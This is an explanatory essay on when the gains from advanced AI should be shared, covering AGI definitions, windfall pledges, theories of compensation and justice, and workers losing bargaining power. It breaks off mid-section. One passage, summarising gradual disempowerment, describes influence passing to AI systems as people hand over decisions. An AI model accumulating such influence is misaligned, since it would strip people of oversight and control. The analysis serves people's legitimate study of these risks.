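# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI: must distribution keep pace with progress toward AGI?

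## What is to be shared, and what "along the way" means

Artificial intelligence may become able to do much of today's paid work and to produce medicines, software and knowledge that people could not produce alone. Under ordinary property and tax rules, much of the resulting income would go to whoever owns the systems. AI developers, governments and philosophers widely agree that the gains should spread further, but they disagree about timing. Some hold that sharing, or at least a binding promise to share, must come while companies are still building the technology. Others would wait until the wealth exists, or treat its distribution as a separate problem from building AI well.

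The promise of shared benefit entered the field from philosophy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, the principle is that developers should create superintelligence (general AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom wanted agreement early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most. The drawback is that few people yet think the matter important.

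AI researchers who met at Asilomar in California took up the idea three years later. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed, close with a near copy of Bostrom's principle and contain two broader ones. The shared benefit principle reads "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the shared prosperity principle extends the economic gains to all of humanity. Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who gave much the same reason as Bostrom for speaking up early. He said the signatories were declaring, before anyone knew who would get the technology first, that it would not be the winner's private good. In 2018 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, put "broadly distributed benefits" at the head of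 its charter and committed to using any influence it obtains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all.

None of these texts names a payer, an amount or a date. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) made the related complaint that the Asilomar wording could mean anything from keeping some of the benefits away from giant internet companies to benefiting literally everyone. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis from long-term safety towards who gains from automation, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), promises "universal prosperity" and suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models, but he gives no amount or date either.

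### AGI and transformative AI

AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the cognitive work humans can do, but more exact definitions differ. OpenAI's charter uses an economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people and combines ten equally weighted cognitive abilities into a score, with 100% meaning AGI.

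A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, notes that psychological definitions omit the ability to act autonomously, which the charter requires. It also reports that systems evaluated in 2024 and 2025 had a "jagged" profile, strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories, so they did not match an educated adult, however well they did particular jobs. Google DeepMind's researchers treat general intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on that view. If they are right, AGI may not arrive on any particular day. Anyone who promises to share "once AGI exists" has therefore left the due date open to argument, and has an interest in the strictest definition because it would put that date off longest.

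Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effect on the world. The definition in use comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which describes it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrower systems might meet this definition, and an AGI that its developer kept in a laboratory would not. The term is often more useful than AGI for questions of distribution, since the amount there is to share depends on what AI does to the economy.

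### Four kinds of benefit

The most familiar candidate for sharing is company profit, the revenue left after costs. Profit is different from the market value of a company's shares, which reflects what investors expect the company to earn in future. A firm can lose money every year and still be worth a great deal. Altman describes OpenAI as buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". If a firm in that position pledged a tenth of this year's profits, it might give away nothing. If it gave away a tenth of its shares, the recipients would immediately own something valuable, but they would also take on the risk that the price falls.

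Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* defines consumer surplus as the difference between the most a person would pay for a product and its actual price. This surplus never appears in a company's accounts. Someone who uses a free chatbot and would have paid $30 a month for it has a surplus of $30 a month.

Economists can estimate the total by asking people how much money they would need to give the product up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues put this question to about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). Each user saw one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would go without all such tools for a month in exchange for it. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to calculate an average valuation of $124.50 a month, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million adult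 users. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025. Nguyen's later estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

The answers are hypothetical, and the valuations are heavily skewed. The median in March was only about $11 a month, so half of the users would have given up their chatbots for roughly that or less, and a minority accounts for most of the total. The total may also be too low, because the calculation caps valuations at $500, an amount that 12% of respondents refused. Still, the size of the figure explains much of why people talk past one another about sharing AI's benefits. Someone who counts consumer surplus can say that companies already pass on most of the value of AI, while someone who counts profits and shares can say that hardly anyone outside the firms and their investors has received anything. Both can be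 right, because a laid-off translator may get real value from a free chatbot but can't use that value to pay rent.

Non-monetary goods, such as new medicines, are the remaining kind of benefit. These can be shared without giving everyone access to the AI that helped produce them. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) give the example of a drug-discovery system. Few people would gain from using one directly, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. A small group of authorised researchers could run the system under restrictions while anyone in need received the medicines. Seger and colleagues also distinguish sharing the use or profits of AI from sharing its governance, meaning a say in decisions about it. A population could have plenty of AI-made goods without having that say.

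### Benefit-sharing, predistribution and redistribution

Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI more widely than markets would alone. Similarly, a wind-farm operator might share its gains by paying the neighbouring village a yearly sum, whereas selling the village electricity at the going rate would not count, even if the villagers gained from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for attempts to help other countries obtain the benefits of AI, economic or otherwise, sooner than they would on their own, by sharing the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, or money. The paper also takes seriously the possibility that deliberate sharing might add little, because software spreads easily and commerce could carry the benefits everywhere quickly.

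Two terms for how a society might share AI's benefits, redistribution and predistribution, come from an older debate over inequality. Redistribution taxes and transfers the incomes that markets produce, as with tax-funded food assistance. Predistribution changes who has assets, skills or bargaining power before the income arrives, as a minimum wage does by raising what an employer pays. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, who introduced the term "predistribution" in a 2011 talk in Oslo, explains both in a radio interview, On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Predistribution Solution* concedes that policies don't always fit neatly into one category. School spending that favours poor children, for example, does some of each. Hacker's hard case is Alaska, where every resident gets a cheque from a publicly owned investment fund that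 holds oil revenue. The cheques look like redistribution, but he counts them as predistribution because Alaskans own the oil land in common.

Sharing the benefits of AI "along the way" means transferring money, ownership or access while AI is still advancing, without waiting for a milestone. The phrase refers only to timing, and both predistribution and redistribution can happen early or late. A tax on AI companies that starts next year and pays for cheques to every household would be early redistribution. If a law handed out shares in AI companies the year after AGI arrived, that would be late, but it would still be predistribution with respect to all later income. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, comes close to equating predistribution with sharing early and redistribution with sharing late. It calls for broadly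 distributed abilities to contribute to the value of AI "along the way", and its suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, pooling computing power between countries, and favouring applications that extend what workers can do over those that outcompete them.

### Three moments and four positions

Unemployment insurance shows why even "early" and "late" are too imprecise. A legislature passes the law, a worker loses her job perhaps twenty years later, and the money reaches her some weeks after that. The commitment, the trigger and the receipt happen at different times, and someone who says the insurance "came in time" might mean any of them.

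A trigger is a measurable condition that starts or enlarges a transfer, though some conditions are much easier to measure than others. OpenAI's charter includes a hard one for a different kind of promise, which is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and start assisting it. Its example of a triggering condition is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to forecast those odds, probably under commercial pressure to estimate them lower. An unemployment rate or an audited profit would leave less room for dispute.

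Different combinations of the moments yield four positions on when to share.

| Position | Commitment | Trigger | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share continuously from now | Now | None | From now on, as AI advances |
| Commit now, pay later | Now, binding on a particular giver | Usually a distant event, such as enormous profits | After the event, if it ever happens |
| Share when a trigger is met | A rule that lawmakers can adopt or revise up to the event | A measured change, such as a rise in unemployment | Once the measure moves, perhaps long before AGI |
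| Decide after AGI | None in advance | None in advance | Whenever later institutions choose |

The two middle positions, committing now to pay later and sharing when a trigger is met, overlap. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), the best-known example of the first, proposes that AI firms promise to donate much of any extremely large future profits, so it also has a trigger. It differs from the second position by insisting that firms be bound before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. People who prefer to share when a trigger is met care more about evidence. They want transfers to follow observed job losses or gains, and they may be content with an ordinary law that a later parliament can repeal. A person can also consistently hold different positions on different benefits, such as wanting free access to AI now, a binding pledge about profits, and a decision about everything else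 after AGI.

Separating the agreement to share from the payments also removes some apparent contradictions. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that people should want an insurance-like scheme for sharing the gains while nobody knows who will build superintelligence or where. They also suppose, for illustration, that after a vast economic boom 5% of world output might pay everyone $40,000 a year, whereas a similar scheme today would cost a much larger share of output and give people much less. Together, these points are a reason to agree on the scheme soon, while that uncertainty lasts, and to delay the payments until after the boom.

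### Three readings of "must"

People who say that distribution must keep pace with progress can mean that justice requires it. Bostrom and colleagues make an argument of this type about a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence risks catastrophe, she shares that risk without having agreed to it, so fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. The argument would hold even if sharing had no effect on how AI develops. It establishes that she is owed a share more clearly than it establishes when she should receive it.

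Others mean that sharing will fail if people leave it until later. They worry about lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change once established. If machines replace workers, the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) falls, and owners have less reason to compromise with people whose work they no longer need. Huang and Manning add that a company earning more than 1% of world output might be able to overturn, circumvent or ignore an earlier promise to give away some of its earnings. Someone could accept this prediction about power while thinking that nobody is owed anything, and evidence that governments can still tax the richest firms would count against it.

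The remaining reading is that AI progress itself will go badly, or lose the public's consent, without sharing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models part of this claim mathematically. Firms in the model race to build transformative AI, and the race becomes more dangerous the more each firm minds losing to a rival. If every firm has pledged to give away part of any windfall, the winner keeps less, which narrows the gap between winning and losing and reduces the pressure to take risks. The pledge has to be in place during the race, but the money can be paid afterwards. This result is theoretical and depends on firms behaving as the model assumes.

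Cullen O'Keefe, who led the writing of *The Windfall Clause*, makes a similar case about nations and the public in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020). He hypothesises that countries that expect to lose their industries and get nothing back may take destabilising steps, and that credible arrangements made in advance would make such steps less likely.

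A person can hold one of these views and reject the other two. Imagine a state governor who decides on permits for data centres. She thinks that investors took the financial risk and owe the public nothing beyond their taxes. She is also confident that legislatures in 2040 will be able to tax AI companies as they tax everyone else. But residents keep voting down the data centres, and she believes they will continue until they get some of the money. She therefore backs a yearly payment to every household, starting now. She would set it at whatever level wins the votes and end it if the opposition faded. Someone who thinks households are owed the money would consider it wrong to cancel the payment. Someone worried about lock-in would object even before it was cancelled, because households would have no leverage over the companies once the governor ended it.

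## Who is owed a share, and does justice say when?

Anyone who thinks AI companies owe households money has to say why. The usual answers are that everyone helped make AI, that everyone bears its risks, or that some people lose their livelihoods to it. The answer determines who is owed money and when it is due.

### Common inheritance

AI models learn from text, images and code that hundreds of millions of people made, and they build on science that taxpayers funded. Few of these people have received anything in return. Some argue that AI companies owe them a share, because people who supply an essential input to a profitable product have a claim on part of what it earns.

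Senator Bernie Sanders used this argument in June 2026 when he introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. He said in the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". The bill, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*, says a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" people's creative work, and it treats AI as a public resource like oil under publicly owned land.

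The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signatures, calls the gains from AI "a rightful inheritance". Its founder, Scott Santens, has campaigned since 2013 for universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Signatories promise to put some of their AI-related earnings into cash-transfer programmes and to support a basic income as everyone's dividend. In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, Santens suggests that people with resources to commit give 1% of their wealth or 5% of their income, and asks everyone else to sign in solidarity. He concedes that private giving can't pay for a basic income at scale, so he also wants taxes on wealth or companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith have signed.

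The objection that each person's contribution is tiny does not show that contributors are owed nothing. A large language model would come out much the same without any one person's writing in its training data, so a firm that paid contributors for the difference their own words made would pay almost nobody. But an investor who owns one share in a billion could also withdraw without affecting the company, and she still collects her dividend. She does have a contract, which the writer lacks. A small contribution would earn a small sum. If AI firms made $1 trillion a year in profit and gave a tenth of it equally to the world's 8 billion people, each would get $12.50 a year.

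It is harder to explain why AI developers in particular should owe this debt. The telephone depended on physics that its inventors did not discover, and novelists learn from earlier novelists. If drawing on shared knowledge creates a debt, nearly every business has one, and governments may already collect it through ordinary taxes. Defenders can reply that AI developers copy the material itself to train on it, and that their products compete with the people who made it. The competition matters more, because people would have little to complain about if the copying harmed nobody. But the argument then rests on harm rather than on the use of shared knowledge, which gives illustrators and translators a much better claim than the public at large.

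The comparison with oil has a similar problem. When a company pumps a barrel from public land, the public has one barrel fewer, and the state that owned it could have charged for it. Training a model doesn't use up the world's knowledge, and, copyright aside, nobody owned that knowledge. Sanders's plan would also pay its dividend only to people in America, even though a Kenyan blogger has as good a claim as one in Vermont if all of humanity built AI.

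Under Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, there is no such debt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* divides the theory into justice in acquisition, transfer and rectification. People are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received from someone who was entitled to it, however unequal the result, and past injustices call for repair. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street. He thinks a man who enjoyed listening doesn't owe them a day's work when his turn comes, since he never agreed to the arrangement. By the same reasoning, scientists who published their results for anyone to use can't later demand payment from people who made money from them.

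Nozick's theory does support one claim to a share. If a company took copyrighted books without permission, it owes rectification now, because the wrong has already happened. The money would go to the authors, though, so this claim would not justify a basic income for everyone.

Under the inheritance argument, when people are owed a share depends on what they inherited. If they inherited part of AI's returns, a company that still loses money owes them nothing yet. If they inherited part of the asset, they own it from the start, as children who inherit a house own it before anyone sells it. Sanders's bill fits the second version. The pledge also promises to "begin right now", but its stated reason, that "every month of inaction narrows the window to act", is a forecast about politics. Late payment with interest would satisfy heirs who live to receive it.

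### Imposed risk

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a girl in Azerbaijan who never agreed to share the risks of superintelligence should get a share of its benefits in proportion to the danger. Almost everyone alive is in her position and should get such a share too. Because the argument is based on risk, it works even if nobody outside the AI companies contributed anything.

Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not the harm occurs, particularly when nobody could make up for the harm afterwards. A factory that poisons a river can pay the people who fall ill, but nobody can pay the victims of an extinction, so any compensation for that risk has to be paid either before people face it or after they have survived it.

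American regulators value reductions in the risk of death at more than $10 million per life saved. At $10 million, compensation for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would be $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion for 8 billion people. That is nearly the output of the entire world in 2017, which Bostrom and colleagues put at $81 trillion. The $10 million figure comes from a rich country, and people in poor countries accept less money for the same risk, but valuing their lives below a Californian's would be hard to reconcile with an argument from fairness. No developer could pay anything close to this before succeeding, but it could give people a binding promise of a share in the success.

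The argument is therefore compatible with committing now and paying later. Bostrom and colleagues would give a share to at least everyone alive when the dangerous transition occurs. A 75-year-old alive then would face the same risk as a child but have much less time to enjoy the proceeds, so the payments could not come long after the transition. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the dangers they impose on strangers, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to strangers, could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

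A separate question is whether payment can justify imposing a risk of death at all. A man who fires a gun over a sleeping neighbour's head and leaves $10,000 on her doorstep has wronged her, even if she would have taken the deal when awake. Yet people impose small risks of death on one another all the time without asking. Most people accept the risk that drivers pose to pedestrians, for example, because nearly everyone gains from having roads and traffic rules keep the danger low. Sharing the benefits of AI could make its risks more like those of driving, but not by itself, since paying road tax doesn't excuse a drunk driver. Sharing the benefits seems necessary to justify the risks, but far from sufficient.

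Some people would require public consent rather than the payments this argument calls for. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Someone who holds this view would not accept a dividend as a substitute for consent, however early it was paid. Even with public buy-in, a majority can accept a risk on behalf of a minority who would have refused it.

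### Compensation that people live to receive

A translator who loses half her income to AI has a more direct complaint: others became richer while she became poorer. Economists have two tests for such a change. It passes the Pareto test if at least one person ends up better off and nobody ends up worse off, which almost no real policy achieves. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed an easier test, which a change passes if the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Kaldor's example, Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should be compensated was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

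Suppose AI brings one group a gain of $300,000 and costs ten translators $10,000 each, or $100,000 in all. The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test immediately, because the total gain is larger than the total loss. It passes the Pareto test only if the winners pay each translator at least $10,000. If they pay exactly that, they keep $200,000 and the translators are back where they started.

Suppose instead that the payment comes fifteen years later, when two of the ten translators have died. The winners could pay 10 to each of the eight survivors, but the two who died would never have recovered their loss. Or the winners could divide the full 100 among the survivors, giving them 12.5 each. That would match the total loss, but the survivors would get more than they lost and the dead would still get nothing. At 3% interest a year, a debt of 100 grows to about 156 over fifteen years, which the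 winners can afford, but interest makes up for a wait only if the creditor lives to receive it. Once the first translator died unpaid, no later payment could make the change pass the Pareto test.

Her children might benefit later, but *Everyone Gains*, an essay on economists' habit of claiming that progress benefits everybody, points out that not everyone has children. Even for those who do, money for a daughter in 2041 does not pay her mother's rent in 2027. The eight survivors have a similar problem. A translator who sold her house in the second year and is repaid with interest in the fifteenth has still spent thirteen years without it.

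Set out in steps, the argument about timing is this:

1. The spread of AI leaves some people worse off for years, even as total income rises.
2. A larger gain to other people does not make up for that loss. Only payment to the losers does.
3. Money that arrives after a person's death does not compensate her.
4. Over a long delay some of the losers will die, and nobody can tell in advance which.

Compensation therefore has to begin soon after the losses do. The argument does not depend on AGI or on how rich the winners eventually become.

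The first step depends partly on evidence. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines the fraction of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs, transfers or other sources. If it is above 1, they end up with more income than before. Economies have often absorbed displaced workers at higher wages eventually, but in past episodes of displacement the fraction has consistently been below 1. AI might break the pattern, since building data centres and power supplies creates well-paid work, though a displaced translator could not quickly move into much of it.

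Economists have long been uneasy about reforms that leave the losers uncompensated. In an 1894 article documented by Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Pareto held that compensation should count only if somebody actually pays it. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, regretted that economic progress "has accumulated a roll of victims", and urged economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation. If nobody pays the losers, the development economist Ravi Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, sees only one way to call the change an improvement, which is to assume that one person's gain cancels another's loss. He compares two reforms that affect two equally poor people. The first gives one of them 100 and takes 30 from the other, for a net gain of 70. The second gives each of them 30, for a net gain of 60. Kanbur chooses the second, accepting a smaller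 total gain so that neither person loses.

The Kaldor-Hicks test can also give contradictory results. Feldman describes an example by Tibor Scitovsky in which two people share two goods. Moving from one arrangement to another passes the test, and so does moving back.

Hicks did not think that losers should always get compensation, and his main reservation applies directly to AI. He thought people ought to allow for some risks in advance, and that for changes such as inventions this was "probably a decisive consideration". That is a fair point against someone who starts training as a translator in 2026, after years of headlines about machine translation, but a poor one against someone who started in 1995. If Hicks is right, each new cohort of workers has a weaker claim to compensation, and the people with the strongest claims are older and will die sooner.

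Another objection is that ordinary competition creates losers every day. When a café opens across the road from another and takes half its customers, nobody thinks the new owner owes the old one anything. One defence of leaving such losses uncompensated is that over many changes most people gain more than they lose. *Harming Irreparably* criticises economists who advocated financial liberalisation knowing it would harm many people, often the most vulnerable. This defence works only if the losses fall on different people each time and those people have enough years left for the gains to reach them. A café owner of 35 may gain from the next change, but a translator of 61 probably won't. If AI takes over most kinds of work within a decade or two, there may be few later changes for anyone to gain from.

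So the argument survives, at least for large losses that people couldn't have planned for. It then meets a practical difficulty over who has the money. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI replaces some workers, while others are needed to build it. As AI becomes more productive, total output rises and the first group's wages fall in absolute terms. A tax on the second group can always make up the loss and leave the second group ahead, but the rate it takes changes along the way. Take the simplest case, with two groups of equal size and equal pay at the start, equal importance in producing final goods, and AI that only the second group can build. Their equations then give these figures:

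| AI productivity | Total output | Wage of workers AI replaces | Tax on winners to restore that wage | Tax on winners to keep the groups' incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 505 | 10 | 9% | 49.5% |

Restoring the losers' old wage takes the largest fraction of the winners' income when AI has become four times as productive, and a much smaller fraction by the last row. The fourth column therefore gives winners a reason to wait, but by the time compensation takes only 9% of their pay, the losers' wages have fallen by nine-tenths. Equal sharing, by contrast, requires a tax rate that keeps rising. The model leaves out a good deal, including any effect of taxes on how many hours people work. It also has no timeline, since its rows are levels of productivity that could be two years apart or twenty.

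Company profits would not cover the early losses either. In Jackson and Kanik's model of a single firm with a monopoly on AI, the firm's profit at first grows more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so a tax on that profit can't fully compensate them until later. People who want AI companies to pay for the damage as it happens are therefore relying on profits that are too small at the beginning, when the first displaced translators need the money.

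Still, the losers can be compensated before the winners pay. In the example, a government could borrow 100 now, pay all ten translators while they are alive, and collect 156 from the winners in fifteen years. If the 300 never appears, taxpayers will have to repay the loan without it. That is a real drawback, but the translators would have lost their 100 either way, and they are badly placed to bear the risk that AI produces less than expected.

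Compensation is also less than many people mean by a share. *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, published by Econlib, imagines a dam that floods farmland to provide power for towns. It notes one objection to the Kaldor-Hicks test, which is that even if the farmers are actually compensated, they may stay poor while rich townspeople become richer. Similarly, once the translators have their 100 back, this argument gives them no claim to any of the remaining 200, and it gives no claim at all to a neighbour whose income never fell.

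### A fair share, or enough

John Rawls's theory does cover the remaining 200. His difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. The principle can permit delay because Rawls judged a society by people's prospects over their whole lives. A few lean years might be acceptable if they led to better lives for the worst off than any other arrangement would. Someone who wants to let AI companies keep their profits for now could make this argument, but would have to show that today's cleaners and carers would be better off, as well as those of 2050. This leaves a loophole, because Rawls compared typical members of social groups, and a group's prospects can improve over fifteen years even if some of its members die before they receive any of the money.

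His preferred kind of society, which he called a property-owning democracy, leaves less room for delay. It relies on the predistribution of capital and skills. Huang and Manning open their Collective Intelligence Project essay with a passage by the political theorists Martin O'Neill and Thad Williamson, who value this arrangement because it protects people from domination and lets them take part in economic life as independent citizens. On this view, if a few firms owned the machines for fifteen years and everyone else depended on those firms, that would be a wrong in itself, and generous payments afterwards would not undo it.

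The sufficiency view, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended in the 1980s, holds that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that line does not matter morally. Kanbur ends up close to this view for practical reasons. Designing separate compensation for every trade deal and every new machine would take more information than governments have, so he favours a standing system that keeps anyone from falling below a social minimum. One of his principles for this system is that "the short term matters", and he writes that someone out of work gets little comfort from hearing that they are bound to find a job in five years.

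Bostrom and colleagues also want a guaranteed floor, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity". It is meant for the world after their imagined economic boom, when giving nothing would be the worst mistake. The floor in the AI Pledge doesn't depend on a boom, and the pledge describes basic income as a good idea with or without AI. The sufficiency view is consistent with the pledge on this point, because it doesn't consider why someone has too little. A welder who can't work because of a bad back has the same claim as a translator who lost her clients to a chatbot. But it is hard to say how much is enough. A line set at bare subsistence would leave many rich countries with little more to do, while one that rises with average incomes would in effect give people a share of the gains.

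Suppose two translators each lose 10 units of income to AI in a country where 25 is enough to live on. One falls from 100 to 90 and the other from 30 to 20. Under full compensation, each gets 10. Under the sufficiency view, the richer translator gets nothing, now or later, and the poorer one gets 5 immediately. Under the difference principle, the poorer translator might get more than 10, or she might get less now if waiting would leave her better off over her whole life, which it probably wouldn't if she is 61.

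## Will people still have the power to demand a share later?

Being owed money is different from being able to collect it. Even if every household has a fair claim to some of the gains from AI, somebody has to make the owners pay. A common argument for settling the terms early is that ordinary people have the power to do this now and may lose it:

1. Ordinary people get a share of a country's wealth largely because governments and companies need their work, their taxes and their consent.
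2. Advanced AI will make governments and companies need them less.
3. Whoever holds the wealth by then will be able to block redistribution.
4. People therefore have to secure their share while others still need them.

### How people could lose their leverage

Even ministers who care only about revenue and staying in office have good reasons to build a school in a poor town. The pupils will grow up to pay taxes, work in hospitals and serve in the army, and their parents vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. They do it explicitly when they vote or boycott a company, and implicitly because no government or company can run without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived in a society without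 it.

AI could remove each of the reasons for building the school. If machines do most of the work, the pupils will earn little and pay little tax, so the school won't pay for itself. The government would raise its money from AI companies instead. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put corporate taxes at 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, so relying on them would greatly change whom finance ministers need to please. Strikes would lose their force, since a company that can run without its staff loses little when they walk out. A government with automated surveillance and autonomous weapons might no longer need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

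People could lose the leverage their work gives them without becoming poorer. If the economy grew twentyfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, total pay would still rise by two-thirds. People could also keep that leverage while earning a small share of income. Dockworkers earn a tiny fraction of national income but can stop a country's trade, because nobody else can unload the ships. Leverage depends on whether others can do without the work, which the labour share measures only roughly.

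Wages might even be a misleading sign of workers' future bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do everything. The remaining human tasks become more valuable for a while because everything else depends on them. If that is right, workers will have the most bargaining power shortly before they lose it, and good pay will give them little reason to use it.

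### What closes, and who ends up with the power

Drago and Laine name their version after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who gets his money from oil wells has little reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to neglect people in the same way. The effect could be stronger with AI, because extracting oil takes some workers and the oil eventually runs out.

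Drago and Laine don't think resource wealth always leads to misery. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and both had autocratic rulers. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, child deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, think autocrats become generous when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt such threats would work against a government with advanced surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also point out that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it passes.

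In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can lose influence without a greedy ruler taking it from them. Companies and countries hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to those that don't. Influence may pass to AI systems as well as to a rich elite, and people may grow richer for years as this happens. Kulveit and colleagues are also more pessimistic about redistribution. Someone who lives on a government payment no longer supports the government through taxes, and the government can threaten to stop the payment. Redistribution would then protect people from the market but make them more dependent on the state, just as the state has less reason to listen to them.

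*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, because voters who noticed early enough that they were losing influence could block data centres or ban some uses of AI.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel focus on who owns the machines. Until now, extra capital has tended to raise wages. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. If robots can do all the work, extra machines remain useful without extra people, and owners' share of total income approaches 100%. Incomes would then be at least as unequal as wealth is now. The Gini scale measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.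 American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, American wealth 0.75, and ownership of publicly traded shares over 0.9. The highest score on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The gap would widen further if rich families kept earning higher returns than poorer ones. They tend to now, partly because most small investors can't buy into private companies. Suppose one family has $10 million growing at 25% a year and another has $10,000 growing at 20%. The first family starts out 1,000 times richer and is about 3,400 times richer after thirty years. About a quarter of Americans would start with nothing to invest, so they would gain nothing from these returns.

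All this is a reason to spread ownership before full automation. But Trammell and Patel reject part of the argument about lost leverage. They expect that, as long as democracy lasts, redistribution within a country will get easier. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters resent inherited fortunes more than high salaries.

They worry more that capital can move abroad. If investments earn 5% a year, an investor who puts all her new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. If they earn 100% a year, she needs only one year. The country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and could then ignore any sanctions. On this account, an international agreement to tax capital is the thing most likely to become impossible. *Will AI Prove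 Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) questions the claims that the labour share will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the economy could get "stuck on the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" and that this might be very hard to reverse. He is less clear about what would keep it there. Governments have usually worried that higher taxes would slow growth, but Amodei expects AI to make growth so robust that this matters much less, and he writes that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. That would make sharing easier to afford, so the obstacle would have to be political. Elsewhere in the essay he describes a possible one, a drone army that obeys unlawful orders when trained human soldiers would be more likely to object. Amodei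 runs one of the companies that would profit from hypergrowth, so he has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the inequality.

### What oil has done to democracy

Oil is the best available test of whether governments treat citizens worse when they need them less, because it gives governments a large income that doesn't come from taxing citizens. But researchers can't simply compare countries with and without oil, because those countries differ in many other ways and bad government can itself affect how much oil a country finds and pumps.

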